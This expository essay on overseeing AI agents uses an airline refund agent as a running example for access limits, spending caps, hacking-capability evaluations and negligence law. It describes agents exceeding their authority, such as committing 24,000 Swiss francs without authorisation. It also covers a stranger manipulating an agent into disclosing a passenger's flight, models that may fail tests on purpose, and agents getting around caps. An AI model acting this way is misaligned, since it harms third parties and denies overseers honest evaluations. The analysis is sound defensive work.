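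Neither reason for the change was that the proofs had failed, but it moves the program's immediate effort from controlling powerful AI to securing the software around it, where proof has a better record. The program runs until the end of 2027. Ammann lists open questions for the program, including how quickly formal methods can spread beyond cybersecurity and whether frontier models will remain steerable enough through 2030 to help with the work.

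## Bounding knowledge from withheld permissions and lack of ability

Most overseers will never prove anything about an AI agent, but they still rely on it being unable to do some things. An agent can cause an outcome only if it has both the access and the skill. The airline's refund agent lacks the access to rebook a passenger, however capable its model is. A weak model with full access to a bank's payment system might still be unable to work out how to steal anything. The overseer decides how much access an agent gets, but she has to find out how skilled it is, and its supplier may make it more skilled with the next update.

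### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. A permission can be much narrower than access to a whole tool. The refund agent needs to look up only the booking of the customer who wrote in, and to send money only to the card used to pay for the ticket.

Surapani and colleagues pair this principle with complete mediation, the security term for checking each action when the agent calls a tool. In a well-designed system, authority also shrinks as one party delegates it to another. If the refund agent hands a medical certificate to a second agent for checking, the second agent should be able to read the certificate but not issue a refund.

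In practice, the servers that supply agents with tools often have broad access to the machines they run on, according to research cited by Surapani and colleagues. They also cite a count of 177,436 publicly available agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. If the airline's staff keep connecting new tools, a list of what the agent cannot do will soon be out of date.

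### The worst month

Spending caps turn a withheld permission into a number. Suppose the airline lets its agent pay at most 200 dollars per refund, once per request, and sends larger claims to human staff. With that cap alone, an agent that paid the maximum on every request would still cost the airline 20 million dollars a month. A cap on each payment does little for the total when there are so many payments, so the airline adds a daily cap. Suppose proper refunds of 200 dollars or less come to about 80,000 dollars on an ordinary day. The manager sets the cap at 100,000 dollars, after which the agent can pay nothing until midnight. In a 30-day month, the most it can now lose is

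30 × $100,000 = $3 million.

This bound holds even if every payment goes to a fraudster. It is 1,500 times the 2,000 dollars a month the airline would expect to lose if the agent wrongly paid one request in 10,000. The manager needs both figures, because the bound is the most she could lose if the forecast is badly wrong.

A cap does not reveal errors that stay below it. An agent that paid 1,000 forged claims a month would lose about 6,700 dollars a day, and adding that to the usual 80,000 would never reach the limit. A lower cap would catch more, but it would also stop proper refunds after a storm, when the most customers need them.

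Expiring credentials limit how long a mistake can continue. If the agent's login to the payment system expires every seven days unless the manager renews it, the agent can lose at most 700,000 dollars between renewals. But if she renews it out of habit, without checking what the agent has done, it can still lose 3 million dollars a month.

Making actions reversible reduces the loss further. Suppose the payment system holds each refund for two days, during which staff can cancel it. If the manager discovers at the end of the seventh day that every payment was wrong, she can cancel the last two days' refunds, and the loss falls to 500,000 dollars. But nobody can take back an email once the customer has read it. An overseer can therefore allow actions she can undo more freely and save her checks for the rest.

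### Harmless permissions that combine

The agent has four permissions: it can read customers' messages, look up bookings, pay refunds and send email. Each is reasonable for an agent that handles refunds. But on many airlines' websites, anyone with a passenger's surname and booking reference can change the booking. If a stranger persuades the agent to confirm another passenger's details by email, the stranger can then move that passenger to a different flight, even though the agent itself cannot change bookings.

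Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Agents are especially prone to this because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, strangers can send instructions to the inbox an agent reads.

The agent could also use email to get around the spending cap. If it wrote to 10,000 customers promising each a refund of 500 dollars, the airline might have to honor the promises or dispute them. That would put 5 million dollars at stake, even though the agent had made no payments.

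Reviewing permissions one at a time will miss such cases, and there are too many combinations to review them all. With *k* permissions, the number of combinations of two or more is

2^*k* − *k* − 1.

Four permissions make 11 combinations of two or more, which a careful manager could review in an afternoon, but twenty make more than a million, even before she considers the order of the actions or how often the agent repeats them.

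Surapani and colleagues find limits on combined actions hard to enforce. Spending limits are the easy case, because a program can add up the payments and compare the total with a cap. Nobody has an equally simple way to add up disclosures. One email might confirm that a passenger is traveling, another might give the date, and a third might name the hotel. A burglar who read all three would know when the house will be empty.

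Often the best remedy is to narrow one of the permissions. If the agent can send email only to the address on the booking, and only by filling in approved templates, it can't give a stranger another passenger's details or invent promises. This would be less convenient, since a customer with a new address would have to call. Alternatively, rules that track where information came from, like those Palumbo and colleagues enforce, would leave the agent more freedom.

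All of these limits work only if the agent cannot get around them. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The limit set by a withheld permission therefore depends partly on the other kind of limit, the agent's lack of skill.

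### The inability claim

An inability claim is a claim that a model lacks the skill to cause a given harm. Developers and governments usually base it on tests in which the model tried and failed. The argument has four premises:

1. The test covers the harm.
2. The testers tried the model at full strength.
3. The model failed.
4. A model that fails in the test will also fail in use.

If all four are true, the model cannot cause the harm. Each is open to an objection, and hacking tests provide good examples.

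A test may leave out the way the harm would really happen. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that tests should go beyond capture-the-flag exercises (self-contained hacking puzzles) and undefended vulnerable systems. Leaving out defenders makes a test easier than a real attack, so failing it is stronger evidence of inability. But leaving out employees can make a test harder, because the model has nobody to deceive, so a model that fails to get into a simulated company without staff might still get into a real one.

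A model's full strength is also hard to measure. With its safeguards on, a model may refuse a task it could have done, and a model that recognizes the test might fail on purpose. Results also depend on how many tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes, the testers pay for. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, based one estimate of hacking ability on a limit of 2.5 million tokens, but a criminal with more money could allow more.

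A model that fails a task repeatedly may still be able to do it. Suppose it fails all 12 attempts. By the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule, its true chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 22 percent, since 0.78¹² is about 0.05. At that rate, another 12 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success. A pass-or-fail score also hides near misses, because a model that usually gets two-thirds of the way through a task receives the same score as one that cannot start. AISI built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten.

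Finally, a model in use may have help that it lacked in the test. RAND's researchers saw one model build on another model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. A test that gives every model a fresh target would miss this. The model in use may also be a newer version than the one tested. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* describes a later version of Mythos Preview, with the same name, that doubled the original's success rate on The Last Ones.

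No number of failures can prove that a model is unable to do a task, because a single success would refute the claim. Failures are still evidence of inability, especially when the model had every advantage and made no progress.

### The Zero Energy result

On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported an unusually clear case of a newer model succeeding where an older one had failed. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest simulated network and represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, it had no way in deliberately left for models to find, and experts had reviewed its design for security.

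OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. Without human help, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished (an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short), and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, a success rate of at least 78 percent in these conditions. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

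The test conditions affect what an overseer can conclude. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect public use, where the safeguards are on. The models had no internet access. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists further limits. The network had automated defenses but no security team watching it, so the test could not show whether the models would escape detection. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

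A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login details, but they effectively started with a foothold inside the network. The result is therefore better evidence that they can take over a network from inside than that they can break in from outside. The error is also a small example of an access limit that failed without its owners noticing in time.

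The failure of the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is not firm evidence of inability. Thesis9 notes AISI's view that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. The two newer models' successes do show ability, and AISI regards them as a minimum for what those models can do.

### How quickly inability claims expire

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay unsolved for much longer than it did. Other hacking tests have gone the same way:

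| Task | Finding of inability | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking exercises | No model could complete one before April 2025 | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time in AISI's April 2026 report |
| The Last Ones | No model had finished it before April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system | No earlier model had passed | A later version of Mythos Preview passed 3 of 10 attempts |
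| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt | GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs |

Estimates of how fast AI hacking ability is improving have gone out of date. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

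METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, makes similar estimates for a broader set of tasks, most of them in software. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

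A doubling time gives an inability claim a rough expiry date. If the best models have a horizon of *h* hours, a harmful task takes a skilled person *H* hours, and the horizon doubles every *d* months, then models will reach the task after about

*T* = *d* · log₂(*H*/*h*) months.

Suppose a fraud against the airline would take a skilled person 108 hours, four times the current horizon. That is two doublings, so the claim that models cannot do it would hold for about 7.2 months. It would stop holding sooner in practice, because the formula gives the date when models succeed half the time, and a fraudster might accept one success in ten.

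The date is only approximate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. However, a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. That would move the expiry date for the airline's fraud by more than four months, to anywhere between about 3 and 11.5 months away.

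Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR (2026) also cautions that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts months requires collaboration. A fraud that depends on winning an employee's trust over several weeks could therefore be harder or easier for an AI than the formula suggests.

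Some findings of inability still hold. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports that neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenges in its top category, "Elite". But in the category just below, the success rate rose from 17 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent with GPT-6 Astra. An overseer who looked only at the Elite scores would see no change and might miss that the claim of inability was getting weaker.

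### What safety frameworks do when a claim lapses

Several AI developers publish safety frameworks describing what they will do when a model gains a dangerous ability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has thresholds called High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

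OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models High. While still testing GPT-6 Astra, it announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain claim that a model lacks an ability, because the developer adds protection without waiting for proof that the model is dangerous. In November, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical, and AISI thinks the Zero Energy result supports that rating for GPT-6.2 Astra.

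The release went ahead even though the threshold was crossed, so OpenAI has to rely on safeguards. OpenAI reports that in tests with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also says that it applies broader refusals and wider monitoring to accounts it considers higher risk, and that it offers a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 only to security professionals it has approved.

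OpenAI could once argue that its models lacked the skill for such attacks, which would have bounded what any user could do with them. A refusal rate of 91.5 percent instead provides predictive knowledge, and 8.5 percent of the test requests still got through. Approving users is closer to a bound because it withholds access from everyone else, but it depends on how well OpenAI checks applicants and whether approved users protect their accounts.

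The substitution is not available for every model. If a developer has published a model for download, users can remove its refusals and nobody can monitor their accounts. An inability claim may then be the only bound. If that claim was wrong, or if users later find a way to get more out of the model, the developer cannot withdraw the copies already downloaded.

An airline that rents its agent's model faces a milder version of the problem. Its $3 million bound assumes that the agent cannot alter the program that enforces the daily cap. The manager may have had good reason to believe this in March but much less by September, after the supplier has replaced the model twice, even though the permissions have not changed. She could make the agent's credentials expire whenever the supplier changes the model, and renew them only after engineers have tested the limits against the new model.

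## Foreseeability in the law of negligence

Suppose a man writes to the airline's refund agent and pretends to be traveling with his former partner. The agent confirms which flight she is on, and he waits for her at the airport and injures her. She may sue the airline for negligence, which means harming someone by failing to take reasonable care. The outcome will depend largely on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the airline's position would have anticipated this kind of harm.

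An airline that pays too many forged claims has been careless with its own money, which wrongs nobody else. If it wants compensation from the agent's supplier, it will mostly have to rely on their contract.

### The steps of a claim

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) lists five things a claimant must show under US law: duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and injury. The airline must have owed the passenger a duty of care and breached it by taking less care than a reasonable airline would. The passenger must have suffered an injury that would not have happened without the breach (factual cause), and the connection between the breach and the injury must be close enough for a court to hold the airline responsible (proximate cause).

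Foreseeability helps a court decide whether the airline owed the passenger a duty of care and whether it took enough care, since nobody can guard against a danger they had no reason to suspect. It also limits how far liability extends if the airline was careless.

In the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty, while a jury usually decides breach and proximate cause. If the judge finds no duty because the harm was unforeseeable, the case ends before a jury hears it. Partly for this reason, Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from the duty decision, but most states have kept it.

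Courts ask what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. Constructive knowledge is what the law treats a person as knowing because a reasonable person would have found it out. If any careful manager would have tested whether the agent gives out flight details, a court can treat this manager as knowing what the test would have shown, even if she never ran it.

As news of a risk spreads, a reasonable person becomes more likely to have learned of it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US case from 2023, lawyers filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. In several early cases like this, lawyers pleaded that they had not known an AI system could make things up. According to *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026), that excuse has lost much of its force since 2024, because professional bodies now direct lawyers to understand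 these tools' abilities and limits before using them. The early cases concerned court sanctions, not negligence, but a lawyer whose client sued over an invented citation would have the same difficulty pleading ignorance.

Restrepo and colleagues also argue that fabrication is foreseeable because a calculable mechanism inside the model produces it. Their evidence comes from a drastically simplified model, and the legal point doesn't depend on it, because a lawyer who has read about *Mata* can foresee invented citations without knowing what causes them.

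### The victim, the kind of harm and the manner

The best-known American case on foreseeability began with a man running for a train in New York. A railroad guard pushed him aboard from behind, and he dropped a package wrapped in newspaper. It contained fireworks, which exploded. The shock knocked over some scales at the other end of the platform, and they injured Helen Palsgraf.

Chief Judge Cardozo ruled against her in *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co* (1928). He held that the guard had not wronged her, even if he had wronged the man with the package, because nothing about the package suggested danger to someone so far away. "The risk reasonably to be perceived defines the duty to be obeyed," he wrote. Judge Andrews disagreed and thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large. In his view, someone who drives recklessly down Broadway is negligent whether or not he hits anyone.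 Andrews would have limited liability only after finding negligence, by asking whether the link between the careless act and the injury was close enough.

The injured passenger does not have this problem, because she is the obvious person to be harmed when an agent reveals where she will be. A stranger who fell in another terminal when the attack caused a panic would have a harder case under Cardozo's rule.

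A foreseeable victim can suffer a kind of harm that nobody could have expected. In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, caught fire and badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water. They were still liable under an older English rule, from the *Polemis* case, because the fire was a direct result of their carelessness.

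The Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal for Australian cases, rejected that rule in *The Wagon Mound (No 1)* (1961). It made liability depend on whether the damage was "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen". The judges thought it unjust to hold a person liable for every direct consequence, however grave, of a slight lapse with some trivial foreseeable effect. In their example, two people suffer the same unforeseeable damage from one careless act, and one of them also suffers minor foreseeable damage. The old rule would compensate that person for both losses and the other for nothing.

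The judges added that a person should not escape liability merely because the harm came about indirectly, if he could reasonably have foreseen the events in between. A stranger who lies to find out where a woman will be may well intend her harm, so the airline can't escape liability just because the attacker made his own decision.

*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a Scottish case, concerns harm of a foreseeable kind that came about in a surprising way. Workmen on a break left a manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. According to the law teaching site E-lawresources, two boys aged 8 and 10 took a lamp down the hole, one of them dropped it, and an explosion caused severe burns. It was foreseeable that a child playing with a paraffin lamp might get burned, but not that the paraffin would vaporize and explode. The House of Lords held that the unforeseeable explosion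 made no difference to liability. In the judgment on BAILII, Lord Reid describes the lamp as "a known source of danger" that "behaved in an unpredictable way".

An airline that knows strangers may talk its AI agent into revealing flight details cannot defend itself by proving that nobody would have guessed which story would work. Even Cardozo, who took a narrow view of foreseeable victims, accepted that a defendant need not have foreseen exactly how an accident would happen.

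Section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, replaces the language of foreseeability with a test based on risk. A careless person is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. The standard illustration is a hunter who hands a loaded shotgun to a child. If the child drops the gun on her foot and breaks a toe, the hunter is not liable, because the risk that made his act careless was that she would shoot someone.

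Confirming a passenger's flight to a stranger is careless because he might use the information to find her, rob her home or change her booking. The attack falls within that risk. If she had instead crashed her car while reading an email from the airline's agent, the airline would not be liable on this ground.

### Precaution cost against expected harm

Foreseeing a danger does not oblige anyone to prevent it at any price. The classic statement of what reasonable care requires comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, struck a tanker and sank. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours, and the court had to decide whether its owner was partly at fault for leaving it unattended. Judge Learned Hand identified three quantities: the probability *P* that the barge would break away, the loss *L* if it did, and the burden *B*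 of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

He concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight.

Suppose testing suggests that the refund agent reveals a passenger's travel details to a stranger once in 50,000 requests, or twice a month. Most of these disclosures do no harm, but a few lead to burglary or worse, and the airline puts the average loss at 3,000 dollars. For each request,

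*P* × *L* = (1/50,000) × $3,000 = $0.06.

The airline could let the agent send email only to the address on the booking, using approved templates. Suppose this would prevent nine-tenths of the disclosures, and the extra customer calls would cost 2,000 dollars a month, or 2 cents per request. The airline could also have a person check every request, which would cost 1 dollar each, assuming two minutes per check and a wage of 30 dollars an hour.

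| Precaution | Cost per request | Expected harm prevented per request |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted email | $0.02 | $0.054 |
| Human review of every request, added to restricted email | $1.00 | $0.006 at most |

Under Hand's formula, the airline is negligent if it leaves email unrestricted but not if it declines to review every request. The second row counts only the disclosures that restricting email would not prevent, because comparing the cost of review with the full 6 cents would exaggerate the value of review.

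Even with a clean test record, the airline would still have to take the cheaper precaution. After 100,000 tests without a disclosure, the expected harm under the 3/*n* rule could still be up to 9 cents per request, while restricted email would cost only 2 cents.

The Privy Council considered the Sydney fire again in *The Wagon Mound (No 2)* (1966), a claim by the owners of two ships damaged at the wharf. It had found the fire unforeseeable in the earlier case, but these owners brought different evidence, and the court found that the Wagon Mound's engineer should have known there was a small risk of fire. Stopping the leak would have cost nothing, so even a small risk was enough for liability. Foreseeability can therefore depend heavily on the evidence of what a reasonable person would have known.

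Juries usually weigh the likelihood of harm, its severity and the available precautions without calculating anything, and nobody can put an exact figure on the average harm from a leaked itinerary. Some scholars also reject this balancing when people may get hurt. Gregory Keating, whose work Abungu discusses, argues that tort law should require people to avert physical harm as far as reasonably possible, even where the costs exceed the benefits. The formula is still useful to an overseer because it identifies what she has to estimate.

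*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that US courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, not merely by common practice. An airline could not defend unrestricted email just by showing that every other airline allowed it. For the same reason, voluntary standards such as the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology may carry legal weight.

### Why prior explanation seldom matters

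To apply these rules, an overseer needs to predict a type of harm, estimate roughly how likely and serious it is, and know which limits would reduce it and how burdensome those limits would be. The airline manager doesn't need to know which activity inside the model made the agent trust a stranger, just as the workmen in *Hughes* didn't need to know how paraffin vaporizes. Under the formula, the manager must restrict the agent's email whether it reveals flight details because it is too eager to help or because its training examples contained few liars.

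Sometimes, though, a precaution is practical only if the overseer knows the cause. If disclosures happened only when the stranger mentioned a sick child, the airline could send just those messages to a person. After a disclosure, a reasonable manager would also try to find out why it happened. If she doesn't, and another disclosure occurs, a court may treat her as having known whatever an investigation would have revealed.

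### How general a description of the harm

Whether an event was foreseeable depends on how specifically one describes it. Anyone could foresee that an airline's AI agent would harm someone, but nobody could foresee that it would confirm Tuesday's flight to a man who mentions a sick child. Passengers' lawyers will therefore prefer the general description, and airlines' lawyers the specific one.

Some legal scholars think AI's unpredictability makes negligence law hard to apply. Yavar Bathaee asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system's own builders cannot. Gabriel Weil answers that courts should hold developers liable if the general risk was foreseeable, even if the specific harm was not. Maarten Herbosch likewise thinks it is enough that a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm. Abungu, who reviews all three, agrees with Weil and Herbosch but thinks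 claimants' biggest obstacle is establishing a duty of care.

Abungu gives the example of a hospital agent that wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. In states such as New York, where judges examine the particular facts before recognizing a duty, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this scheduling error, and it might win before a jury heard the case. Abungu proposes that when courts decide whether a duty exists, they treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behavior that conflicts with what people intended). The developer could still argue to a jury that it took reasonable care, or that the injury was too remote.

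Abungu justifies this by arguing that opacity and unpredictability result from developers' choices. He says they could build simpler, more transparent systems but prefer accurate ones, so they should not benefit when nobody can predict the result. But a simple decision tree could not read a customer's letter and answer it, so the choice is often between an opaque agent and no agent, which weakens his argument. Abungu partly concedes this when he writes that these design choices are why the technology functions as it does. Still, a company that chooses to sell an unpredictable product can at least foresee that it will do unexpected things.

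US law shows signs of moving toward the general description. In a case about a teenager who died after using Character.AI's chatbots, a federal court in Florida treated a duty as arising whenever an action creates a "generalised and foreseeable risk" of harm to others, in the words of the legal blog AI Laws. California's AB 316 also bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a complete defense, that the system acted autonomously.

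Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class but argues that this only helps to establish that someone owed a duty of care, and does not divide fault among the user, the developer and anyone else involved. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about 31,000 dollars) for a sponsorship. Both he and the developer could have foreseen that an agent might exceed its instructions, but that does not determine how much of the loss each should bear.

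Yao proposes that courts use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorized, and then apply existing rules about contractors, employees and professional advisers. A log would show when the refund agent revealed the flight, but not who should have stopped it. Hand's formula may be more helpful for deciding who should have. The airline could restrict email for 2 cents a request, while the company that trained the underlying model might have to change the model's behavior for millions of other users. If the supplier could have made restricted email the default at almost no cost, much of the fault is the supplier's.

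The risk standard in section 29 also suggests how general a description should be. A court can identify the precaution that the airline failed to take and ask what it was meant to prevent. Restricting email is meant to keep passengers' details from strangers. A description that general covers the attack at the airport without making the airline responsible for everything its agent might do. This approach still leaves room for disagreement, and Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues, whom Abungu cites, warn that it is unclear how courts will decide what counts as unforeseeable.

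### The UK statement of July 2026

Few cases about harm from AI have reached the English courts. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a legal statement on how existing law would apply to such cases. The statement covers harm that nobody intended. It does not bind any court, but judges may well find it persuasive.

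The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". According to *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the taskforce traces three difficulties to that autonomy: the relationship between inputs and outputs is unpredictable, the reasoning is opaque, and users have limited control over outputs. These closely match gaps in predictive, explanatory and bounding knowledge. The taskforce still sees no conceptual reason why negligence law cannot deal with AI.

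Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's central conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that an AI system causes by acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". By referring to the "kind" of act, the taskforce adopts the more general description of what must be foreseeable.

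It expects liability to vary along the supply chain. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafting, reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that a careless user and the developer of a narrowly targeted application are both likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The developer of a foundation model, the general-purpose model on which others build applications, is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses.

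One of the taskforce's examples is a tool that helps radiologists read scans. Its developer may owe a duty to patients if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. A supplier that builds an agent to handle airline refunds is in a similar position, because it knows that the agent will have access to bookings and receive messages from strangers. But the company that trained the underlying model may not know that an airline is using it.

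The supplier may therefore be unable to recover from the model's developer what it has to pay its customers, which is why A&O Shearman describes application developers as a "squeezed middle". The taskforce expects contracts to decide most such disputes within the supply chain.

Negligence law is more lenient toward developers and deployers when a bad actor misuses the system. They are unlikely to be liable unless the AI was obviously dangerous or they could and should have prevented the misuse but didn't. The man who deceived the refund agent was a bad actor, but the airline could have stopped him by restricting email.

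The taskforce also says that professionals who use AI are likely to be negligent if they do not vet a new system properly or do not oversee its outputs, and that they should have a "sufficient understanding" of what they use. It adds that a professional may be negligent for not using AI where a competent colleague would have. For an airline that cannot check every request, reasonable oversight probably means checking samples and acting on complaints.

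Explanation matters more when the claimant has to prove causation, because she must usually show that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's breach. The taskforce suggests that experts could run simulations comparing different inputs or guardrails. In the airline's case, an engineer could replay the man's message with email restricted and unrestricted. If the defendant failed to keep the necessary records, a court may draw inferences in the claimant's favor. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) notes that the final statement also added that where several parties' breaches each contributed to a single harm, it may be enough that one of them "materially contributed" to the damage.

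### Hindsight

A court judges foreseeability after the harm has happened, when the harm is most likely to seem predictable. In *The Wagon Mound (No 1)*, the judges wrote that "after the event even a fool is wise" and that only the foresight of a reasonable person can determine responsibility.

People find it hard to judge what was foreseeable once they know what happened. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked some participants whether a city should take a precaution against a flood, and asked others whether a city that had flooded was negligent for not taking it. Three-quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the precaution, but most of the second group found the city negligent. A procedure designed to reduce this hindsight bias made no significant difference.

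AI agents may make the problem worse because they keep detailed records. After the attack, investigators can search a month of logs and will probably find earlier messages in which strangers asked about passengers. The warning seems obvious once they know what to look for, but the manager had 100,000 requests to watch. If she had accepted a forecast of two disclosures a month, a disclosure in March is no evidence that she forecast badly. She may still have been careless to accept that rate when an easy precaution would have lowered it.

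An overseer's dated record of what she expected, and why she chose some precautions over others, gives a court better evidence than her memory. It can also be used against her, since a memo that mentions the danger proves she knew of it. A&O Shearman describes a similar problem for developers, who may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care if they have issued updates to address risks. Constructive knowledge weakens the incentive to avoid keeping records, because a court can find that a reasonable overseer would have known of the danger even if nobody wrote it down.

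### Liability without foresight

Under strict liability, a defendant has to pay for certain harms even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts have long applied this rule to a few especially dangerous activities, such as blasting.

If the airline restricts email, as Hand's formula requires, the agent will still cause an expected 0.6 cents of harm per request, or 600 dollars a month. The injured passengers bear that loss under negligence, because the airline took reasonable care, but the airline bears it under strict liability. Strict liability gives the airline no additional reason to spend 1 dollar on preventing 0.6 cents of harm, but it does give the airline a reason to look for dangers that nobody yet expects it to know about.

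The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, wants strict liability for frontier AI. It compares developing frontier AI to blasting or handling toxic chemicals, and argues that victims can't prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence about design and safety. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, also favor strict or no-fault schemes because human and machine contributions to a harm may be impossible to separate.

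The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan offers a qualified defense of negligence in the summary of his article in The ALI Adviser. He argues that negligence better accounts for the benefits a risky activity brings to others. He also thinks only negligence is broad enough to cover all the ways a developer might cause serious harm, including poorly securing a model's weights and releasing open models. A rule about defective products would not obviously apply to a developer that let someone steal a model that worked perfectly.

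English law imposes strict liability for AI only in limited circumstances. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers defective products, but generally applies to AI only when the AI is part of a physical object, such as a car. Some organizations also owe duties that they cannot delegate. For example, a hospital may be liable for a fault in an outside company's diagnostic tool even if the hospital took all reasonable steps to protect the patient.

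The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will go further. It covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the user installs it or uses it online. Free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. A court may presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

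The directive lets individuals claim compensation for death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data, with exceptions for property and data used for professional purposes. It would not cover the airline's losses from forged claims or a passenger's loss of privacy alone. The injured passenger could claim if she showed that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her injuries.

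One of the directive's defenses still depends on foresight. A manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the manufacturer's control, though member states may restrict this defense. Courts apply the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a supplier cannot plead that its own engineers were unaware of a testing method that other researchers had published. A supplier that keeps updating its agent keeps control of it, and may therefore lose the defense if a defect that nobody could have found at launch becomes discoverable a year later.

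## Informed approval and reliance on what others know

The airline's agent proposes a refund of 180 dollars, supported by a medical certificate, and a supervisor approves it. The certificate is forged. An engineer at the airline already knew that the agent accepts almost anything with a hospital letterhead. That knowledge could have stopped the payment, but nobody had told the supervisor.

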